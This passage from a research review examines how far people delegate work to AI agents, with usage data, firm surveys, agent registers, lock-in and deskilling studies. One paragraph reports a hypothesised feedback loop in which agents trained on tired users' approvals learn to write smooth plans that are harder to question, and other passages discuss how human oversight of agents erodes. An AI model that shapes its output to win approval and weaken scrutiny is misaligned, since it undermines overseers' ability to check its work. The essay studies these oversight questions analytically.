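Higher success did not always mean higher total contributions. The model's agents are also perfectly reliable, unlike real AI agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, finds that success depends on how many players pay a fair share, how many make up for others' shortfalls, and how many pay only if others do. It warns that great inequality may keep people from adopting agents even where agents would help them most.

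Results can change when people choose agents for what they earn. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes two studies in which AI-written strategies or instructions competed over many rounds. In one, players copied the strategies that had earned most, and larger groups ended up selfish and poor. In the other, instructions that evolved according to individual success became selfish, while those that evolved according to the whole group's success stayed cooperative. Participants in laboratory experiments choose an agent once, whereas a firm chooses one every year and looks at what its competitors' agents earned. So the laboratory experiments, which show that delegation can help solve a commons problem, are weaker evidence of which agents a competitive market would select.

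### Commons problems, arms races and other cases

Delegation fits Hardin's pattern best when it uses up something that people rely on without paying for it. Good examples are firms that stop training junior staff and people who pass unchecked AI output into records or research that others treat as reliable. In both cases, those who hold back are harmed along with everyone else, and one person's restraint preserves almost none of the shared resource. Replacing paid workers fits the pattern only if their lost spending doesn't return, as it might not in a slump. Granting agents broad access fits to the extent that outsiders bear the harm from a breach.

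In an arms race, people delegate to get ahead of others, so the gain disappears once the others delegate too, whereas in the example of the thousand delegators the gain of 10 remained however many there were. Suppose two hundred people apply for one job, and each can use an agent that tailors and sends applications to every employer in the country. The first to use one has an advantage. Once they all do, their chances are back where they started and employers have far more applications to read. The competition in Meng's model is of this type, and so is one result in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. In that result, if AI also makes firms more productive, each firm automates more in the hope of winning customers from the rest, but they can't all succeed.

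Price competition can look like an arms race to the people in it. The ten accounting firms may each delegate work to AI agents to undercut the others and end up with the same clients as before, but those clients still benefit from the lower fees. The race becomes wasteful when firms get ahead by giving up something that clients value but can't see, such as a second person's review of the return.

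Many grants of autonomy create neither a commons problem nor an arms race. A hobbyist whose agent sorts photographs all night affects nobody else. If a firm's agent files a client's tax return incorrectly, the client knows whom to blame and can seek compensation, so ordinary negligence law may be enough. Delegation can also benefit others, as in *Choose Your Agent*, where the traders made their counterparts richer.

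Whether a setting puts other people at risk depends on who relies on the work. A programmer who turns on auto mode to write a throwaway script mainly risks losing an afternoon. If they turn it on while maintaining a free software library that thousands of other programs use, and the developers of those programs all assume that somebody has read the code, much of the risk falls on other people.

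## How much has been delegated, and whether the total can be counted

The harm that delegation does to other people depends partly on how much is delegated. The most detailed figures come from the companies that sell agents. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic could see what agents did in unusual detail, but it often couldn't see what happened afterwards.

### What Anthropic could see

The study draws on two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or sending a message. These calls come from Anthropic's public programming interface, through which other companies run their own agents on its models. The second is a set of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from beginning to end because Claude Code is its own product. The researchers could not read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so they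 had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify them.

Claude Code users who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

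It is also unclear how much any one person's use of auto-approve changed. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that often may have trusted it more than others did from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

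In the sample from the programming interface, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. People appeared to be involved less often when the work was complex, in 67% of tool calls for tasks such as writing a compiler compared with 87% for tasks such as editing a line of code.

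The 73% is probably too high as an estimate of how often people steer agents. When Anthropic checked some classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so the company treats its figures on human involvement as upper limits. The 73% may be too low as an estimate of how often people check the results, because someone may check the work after it leaves Anthropic's view. If an agent prepares a tax return with no human input and a partner at the accounting firm reads it the next morning, the study would record that nobody was involved.

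Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. But sampling by tool call overrepresents work done in many small steps. An agent that edits a program two hundred times is two hundred times as likely to be sampled as one that makes one loan decision. The researchers also couldn't tell which actions had real effects. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests, and a trade that an agent ordered may never have reached a market.

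Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever a better model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The study also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile.

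That last comparison is weak, and Anthropic warns against taking it literally. It sets the five hours a person would need against the 42 minutes the agent ran, but an agent that did five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes would leave no gap. Users also have good reason not to walk away from a task the agent fails half the time. The smooth growth is better evidence, although it shows only that something besides new models was lengthening the turns. If Anthropic is right, delegation could grow quickly, and a count from one month would be a poor guide to the next.

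### Later figures from developers

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions, with experts in the subject typically getting about twelve and novices about five.

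These figures measure delegation better than a count of users does, because they distinguish letting an agent build something from letting it choose what to build. But they leave out non-interactive use, such as an agent that a script starts every night. Anthropic calls such use "a substantial share of activity", and agents presumably have the least supervision there.

OpenAI's records show how much an estimate of delegation depends on what one counts. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They all worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that it passed 5 million. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT, OpenAI's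 chatbot, by number of users and by share of the two products' combined output.

| People who used Codex or ChatGPT | Share who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| With personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| With business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Delegation among people with personal accounts looks marginal by the first measure, but by the second it already accounts for about a sixth of what the two products generate.

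Codex and ChatGPT also do not divide neatly into agent and chatbot. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Because far more people use ChatGPT, it could have accounted for more tool use than Codex, and a count of Codex users would leave out all the tool use in ChatGPT.

People have also been giving agents bigger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of personal Codex users who made at least one request that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile ran several at once, for a total of about 71 hours of agent work on an average day. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never had two tasks running at the same time that week. Johnston and colleagues expect counts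 of users and messages to become less informative, and suggest tracking measures such as task difficulty and how long agents run.

Counting finished work gives a different figure again. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a commit is a saved set of changes. Commercial code is mostly private, so the 4.5% would include little work from companies like the one He and colleagues studied.

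### What surveys of firms add

Statistical offices can cover a whole economy rather than one vendor's customers, but most ask about AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts the share at 20% in 2025 for European Union firms with ten or more employees, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reports around 35% for firms of that size in June 2026, nearly three times the level of late 2023.

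A firm can use AI without delegating much to it. Two thirds of the American firms in Bonney and colleagues' survey said AI only augmented their workers' tasks. Only about one business in ten responded to that survey. Among British firms that used AI, 10% said they used it extensively.

Figures on agents are scarcer and harder to compare. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 28.2% of businesses with AI used "virtual agents or chat bots". That category includes both the chat window on a shop's website and an agent that can issue refunds. The ONS lists large language models, image processing and robotics among its types of AI, but not agents.

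*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports much higher numbers. In organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and even in IT, the business function with the highest share, only 12% of respondents were scaling agents, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. An organisation can therefore be among the 40% because of a single department. Most British businesses are also tiny, so the 1% and the 40% may both be accurate.

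Even the simpler question of how many Americans or American firms use AI has several answers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates from late 2025 that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of the labour force used generative AI, and 78% of firms used AI when larger employers count for more. For example, if a town has nine firms with ten employees each and one with 910, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of employees work at a firm that does.

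Weighting explains only part of the gap. It raises the 18% figure to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The ONS suggests that surveys of senior executives, like the one behind the 78%, give higher results because they count any use of AI anywhere in a firm. None of these figures distinguishes AI that acts alone from AI that waits for approval.

### Why the figures do not add up to a total

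When an agent prepares one tax return, the vendor's records might show one user, one session and sixty tool calls. The accounting firm saves three hours, and a statistical office counts one firm that uses AI. No fixed ratio converts these units into one another, because the next return might take ten tool calls and save six hours.

Adding one vendor's figures to another's would double-count programmers who use both Claude Code and Codex. It would also leave out agents that people run on their own computers with freely available models, since the models' developers may receive no record of what those agents do.

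Definitions also change as the products do. Anthropic's February figures count sessions on full auto-approve, while its August figures count sessions that started with the permission checks off, a slightly different measure. Auto mode then became the default, and delegation either jumped that month or hardly changed, depending on whether auto mode sessions count as auto-approved.

Averages can mislead even when everyone uses the same unit. Suppose 100 new users of an agent each run one session, 20 of them on auto-approve. Later, the same 100 people each run another session, now with 40 on auto-approve, and 300 newcomers each run their first, with 60 on auto-approve. The overall share of sessions on auto-approve rises only from 20% to 25%, although it has doubled among the original users.

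| | Sessions | On auto-approve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first: 100 new users | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Later: the same 100 users | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Later: 300 newcomers | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Later: everyone | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The experienced users' rate has doubled and the overall average has risen by only five percentage points, but the number of auto-approved sessions, which is what matters for the total, has grown fivefold. Anthropic's February study gives rates for users with different amounts of experience, but not the number of sessions needed to calculate a total from them. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may also be why the median turn stayed near 45 seconds.

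Economists face a similar problem with national income, which combines goods and services as different as steel and haircuts, and they solve it by using prices. Someone could do the same for delegation by estimating what people would charge for the work agents do. Anthropic tried this for Claude Code in its June study, using freelance job postings, and found that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October and April. The company warns against reading the estimates as actual dollars.

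A total in money would miss much of what the three views disagree about. In the hospital whose agent drafts discharge letters, the letters are worth the same whether a doctor reads all of them or nobody reads any, so the total would not change if the agent became more independent. It also would not change if nobody else could prepare the letters anymore, which would make the hospital more dependent on the agent. No single number can measure both independence and dependence. Researchers can measure each separately for particular products or occupations, and the change over time is probably more useful than the level at any one time.

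### Measures of influence and of shared routines

Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much influence people still have. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates.

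These proposals come closer to measuring what worries people about the total, but they require judgements that ordinary accounts don't contain. If an agent replaces four bookkeepers, the savings appear in the firm's books as profit, so AI's share of income would look like capital's. If a chief executive buys one of three companies that an agent shortlisted from two hundred, it is hard to say whether the executive or the agent mainly made the decision.

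*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) studies delegation through "skills", files that tell an agent how to carry out a particular kind of task. People who work with agents often write skills, and many publish them on GitHub. A skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat because someone took the trouble to specify the work in advance. Lee and colleagues began with 3.8 million skills and kept about 888,000 after removing those that were unreadable, too brief, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work. They then measured how similar in meaning the skills were to nearly 18,000 task descriptions in an American government database, and used the results to give each occupation a score.

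Scores rise with pay among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have more say over how quickly it is made routine.

The index compares occupations and isn't meant to give an absolute level. It also can't show whether anyone runs a skill. One file might be used for a million tax returns and another for none. Firms with valuable routines also have reason to keep them private.

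### Identifiers and registers

If agents carried identifiers, institutions could count them wherever they act. Alan Chan and colleagues developed this idea in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). An identifier would accompany an agent's messages, bookings and payments, so a bank or website could tell it was dealing with an agent and trace the person or firm responsible. A register could then list the identifiers, and logs could record what each agent did.

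Number plates let the police find a car's owner and let a country count its cars, but measuring how far people drive takes odometers. A register of agents would likewise not show how much work agents do, because a single client may use ten thousand agents or share one with thousands of other clients. That information would have to come from logs or from the institutions that agents deal with. In the town with ten accounting firms, the tax office could get an actual total for one kind of work by asking on every return whether an agent had prepared it and whether a person had read it.

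Logs detailed enough to measure delegation could also be used to spy on people. An agent that books someone's medical appointments, moves their savings and answers their letters leaves a detailed record of their life. Chan and colleagues discuss this risk and the power such records could give whoever holds them. Publishing only aggregate results, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces the danger, but outsiders then have to trust the company's classifier.

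Evasion may be harder to deal with. An agent that uses its owner's browser and password looks much like its owner to a website. Someone who runs a freely available model at home can leave the identifier out, and if websites began to turn agents away, honest users would have a motive to leave it out too. The register would then cover cautious companies' agents more completely than the agents people most want to know about.

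Several partial registers exist. The Netherlands publishes a register of algorithms that its public bodies use, Britain publishes similar records, and American federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. The *AI Agent Index* documents the features of dozens of agent products. These lists mostly describe systems and what they are for, so a product's entry would not show how many people had switched it to auto-approve.

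### Who could settle a decision without AI

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, April 2026) examines who has the power to make a decision rather than how much people use AI. It presents the mathematical work that Boudreaux described in his interview. The model uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its agreement is enough to settle the matter, and minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left.

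In the model, AI can erode human agency when people lose their places in decisions, when AI systems gain places, or when AI influences which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the effects by measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

A five-member board that decides by majority can illustrate the metrics. Any three members can settle a question, and there are ten such groups of three. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats. This applies even if no AI has a formal vote, since a director who always votes as an AI agent advises has the same effect as an AI in that seat.

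| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People lose most of their ability to decide without AI while they still have a majority, so tracking only the majority would miss most of the loss. On a five-seat committee, where three votes settle a question, the first AI member reduces the number of possible all-human groups of three from ten to four. With two AI members, people can settle a question without AI only if all three of them agree. With three, people can't settle anything without AI, and the AI members have enough votes to settle any question by themselves.

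The size of the minimal coalitions would not have helped either, because it is three in every row. It is more useful when people lose their seats and nobody replaces them. If the company abolished two seats and kept three human directors, any two of them could decide, so the size would fall to two.

In the model's end state, only one minimal coalition remains, and it is decisive for all choices. The board could reach this state in practice with three AI members if they all ran on the same AI model and always voted alike. Nine of the ten coalitions would still formally include people, but no person's vote could change a result. A single coalition can also be entirely human, as in a company with one owner or a board that acts only when all five directors agree. The number of coalitions is therefore a warning sign only when considered together with who belongs to them.

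Agenda control is the hardest of the mechanisms to measure. If an agent cuts two hundred possible suppliers to three and five human directors then vote, all ten possible three-director majorities contain only humans. To detect the agent's influence, an auditor would have to look at the other 197 suppliers and judge whether the directors would have preferred one of them.

In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. He and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

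Override rates are easy to collect, but like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, they don't show whether people approve carefully or out of habit. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests a way to tell. An auditor could slip a few plainly wrong recommendations into the work of a loan officer or a benefits clerk and count how many were approved.

Moon and Boudreaux's model suits boards, committees and other bodies with known members and rules, and it could support requirements for minimum human participation. It applies less well to a programmer who works alone. Applying it to a company would require access to discussions that most companies keep confidential. The results can't be added across bodies, because ten human coalitions on a parish council don't make up for ten lost at a central bank.

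An ordinary survey may be the most practical way to measure delegation. A statistical office could ask a random sample of firms what their agents may do without approval, whether anyone reviews the work afterwards, and how the firm would cope if the agents stopped. The survey wouldn't need identifiers or logs, and firms would have little reason to lie in confidential answers. But they may not know the answers. When the ONS recently began to ask how extensively businesses use AI and what share of their employees use it, larger businesses were much more likely to say they were unsure.

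## Whether people could take delegated work back

A total that nobody chose matters less if people can undo it. The programmer who turned on auto mode can go back to approving each action by changing one setting. An accounting firm that dismissed its bookkeepers three years ago is just as free to reverse its decision, but it would have to find replacements, teach them the clients' affairs and raise its fees while the other nine firms in town kept theirs low.

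### How a choice locks in

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if another would be better. In the best-known account of how it arises, the economist Brian Arthur showed that if technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can determine which one an economy ends up with, and it may not be the best one (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989).

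Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and no rule sets which side of the road to use. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. A dog runs into the road, a few drivers swerve left, and before long everyone drives on the left. Offering individual drivers a little money to switch sides would then achieve nothing.

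In Arthur's model, firms with different preferences choose one after another between two technologies, and each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's accounting firms choose in turn between AI agents and human bookkeepers. Some firms value human bookkeepers 6 points more than agents. Each firm that has already chosen a method adds 1 point to its value, because the software, training and advice for it improve. Once agents lead by more than 6 firms, even the firms that prefer people choose agents, and the lead can only grow. A 2-point subsidy for human bookkeeping would raise the threshold to 8, which might change the outcome if it came early. If agents led by 50 firms, the subsidy would have to exceed 44 points to change any firm's choice.

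The firms in this model choose once and never reconsider, so it explains why newcomers keep joining the majority but not how hard it is for a firm to leave. At least four things could keep an accounting firm from taking work back from an agent. Its remaining staff may have lost the skill, and the people it dismissed may have found other careers. It may also have rebuilt its work around the agent, for example by promising clients a finished return overnight. Its rivals may go on delegating and charge less. The first three would make switching hard even for a firm with no competitors, whereas the pressure from rivals, like the effect in Arthur's model, depends on what other firms do.

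Lock-in need not be permanent. Sweden drove on the left until the early morning of September 3, 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right at once. No driver could have made the switch alone, and a small payment to each driver would not have brought it about either. But Swedish drivers still knew how to drive. If people have forgotten how to do the work that AI took over, a government order won't restore their skills.

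### Doctors who worked without AI again

The most discussed evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first hundred examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

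The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one or more in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that statistical adjustment may not fully account for differences between the patients before and after. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose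 from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the result. The increase was probably larger, since the second figure omits those first hundred examinations at each clinic.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully without AI because they were used to waiting for it to mark the screen. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI was on. Such a habit could form and fade quickly.

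A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a reversal, because the clinics took the AI away altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

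| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma of any size | 28.4% | Not in the main comparison | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

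The trial does not rule out some loss, however. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. It also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may account for the Polish decline, since the doctors there found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

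In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection during colonoscopies without AI kept improving, especially among those who were already good at it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that the detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is on, and switching the AI off would end it.

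In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or a design that leaves other explanations open. The Norwegian trial, which Sánchez did not include, supports that caution. So far, there is some reason to think that experienced doctors do worse without AI during periods when they also use it, but little reason to think they can't recover.

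### Learners, programmers and pilots

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly measured shorter exposures. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems, and some had AI help with the first twelve. Those participants solved more of the twelve than the others did and skipped fewer. After the experimenters removed the help, they solved fewer than the others and skipped more. Some participants in the first experiment may have used the AI to pass the entry test even though they couldn't do fractions, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this problem.

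The participants more likely became less willing to struggle, since twelve problems are too few for anyone to forget fractions. That unwillingness matters for anyone taking work back, but it may pass after a few days of practice.

People who are still learning could lose more, because they may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment from early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to use a software library that was new to them. Those with AI help did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who used the AI to understand the code tended to score better than those who just had it write the code. This fits Battu's argument that the effect depends on whether AI replaces a person's own search or encourages it.

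Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. If AI has a similar effect, an accountant who has delegated tax returns for years might still fill one in correctly but be slower to notice that the client's figures make no sense.

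### When access ended overnight

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, and Italians lost access for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered.

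The recovery could mean that programmers quickly remembered how to work alone, or that they got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found increased use of tools for evading such blocks, so at least some people got around it.

The drop itself is uncertain. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a later analysis of the ban that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, though less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes another study as evidence that the ban hurt businesses, but that study looked at changes in Italian firms' share prices, which reflect what investors expected rather than how much work people got done.

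ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it. Italian firms had not yet dismissed staff because of it or redesigned their offices around it, and programmers had managed without it the previous autumn. The ban is therefore weak evidence of what a withdrawal would do now, when many firms have used agents for much longer.

More recent interruptions have been too short to fill this gap in the evidence. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users during most of the European working day. Anyone who needed it could leave the work until the next morning, but waiting would not help if a vendor withdrew a product for good. People's own forecasts also provide some evidence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, one said that losing these tools "will decrease my productivity", and another expected to spend much longer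 finding things out. Neither expected to be unable to work. They may be right, but cognitive debt, as Meng defines it, goes unnoticed until the AI fails.

An employer could learn more by running a drill. The accounting firm might turn off its agent for a week in a quiet month and record which returns were late or wrong, and whether the work had improved by Friday. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend, on a larger scale, that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

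### Firms that brought people back

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a firm that changed course. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

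Klarna made a correction when it decided that some customers needed a person, but the assistant continued to handle most of the chats. Later in 2025 Klarna put the assistant's contribution at the work of more than 800 people, and the amount of work the company delegated seems to have gone up.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision more fully. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union objected that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 people they could keep their jobs. Only a few weeks had passed, so the bank still had people who knew the work.

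These cases suggest that speed matters, but two companies are weak evidence about firms in general. Companies that try to reverse and fail have little reason to announce it. Both cases also involve customer service, where many people have experience and a new employee can be useful within weeks. Rebuilding a team of auditors would take longer. Neither case shows that a firm can restore a whole department years after closing it.

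### Whether people who only approve can still judge

Many organisations hope to avoid the problem by keeping a person in charge of checking the agent. If that person stays competent, the organisation can take the work back whenever it likes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the checking itself makes the person less competent.

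In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. AI agents make this harder because users must supervise the agent while trying to finish a job, and the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed the tests. Each shortcut saves time but gives them one less chance to think the problem through.

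Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't report finding it in any particular agent. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, later versions may produce smoother plans that are harder to question.

The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment. It also groups together fatigue and loss of skill, which differ in how easily people can reverse them. Testers in Anthropic's experiment showed fatigue when they rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted, and a break would probably restore much of their attention. Lost skill might take months of practice to rebuild. Most of the direct evidence about agents concerns fatigue and inattention, but the conclusion that people lose the ability to judge depends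 more on loss of skill.

Anthropic, however, found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, which suggests that using agents hasn't made them passive. But some interruptions may be about matters of taste, and counting interruptions doesn't show how many serious errors users missed. People who interrupt are also steering the work, which gives them more practice than approving it would. Active users may therefore keep their judgement while people who only click "approve" lose it.

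Planted errors like those in Anthropic's experiment could help settle the question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers use such "canaries" routinely, so that someone who misses several gets a break, a different task or more training. Repeating the test with the same people over a year would show whether they recover after a rest or keep getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against staff.

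The paper gives two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can learn to work with them. The second reply may weaken if progress slows, and the experienced users who interrupt agents more often might be an early sign of adaptation.

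Several of the paper's remedies would also make it easier to take work back. A firm could require each accountant to prepare a few returns a month without AI, or to write down a view of a case before seeing the agent's. Staff who did this would be better at checking the agent and could replace it if necessary. The firm would pay for the practice every month, though, and might never need it.

### One firm and a whole occupation

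If other firms have kept their bookkeepers, a firm that regrets delegating can hire some of them. It can also copy a rival's procedures or ask a retired partner to come back for a season. Its main difficulty is competing with firms that still delegate, unless clients will pay more for human work.

An occupation has the opposite problem. It could change its professional rules to require all its members to take work back together, as Sweden did with its drivers, so that no firm within its reach could undercut the rest by refusing. But it can't hire from outside itself, so if accountants everywhere had stopped preparing returns by hand, few people would be left to teach newcomers.

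The studies of experienced doctors provide little evidence about this second problem, because those doctors learned to examine patients long before the AI arrived and had a skill to return to. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these less-experienced doctors detect more adenomas. It identifies how training with AI affects their later performance without it as the most important question for future research. A hospital could switch off its AI tomorrow and rely on doctors who trained without it. In thirty years most of those doctors will have retired, and whether their successors can work without AI will depend on how hospitals train people now.

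## Whether the total could be capped

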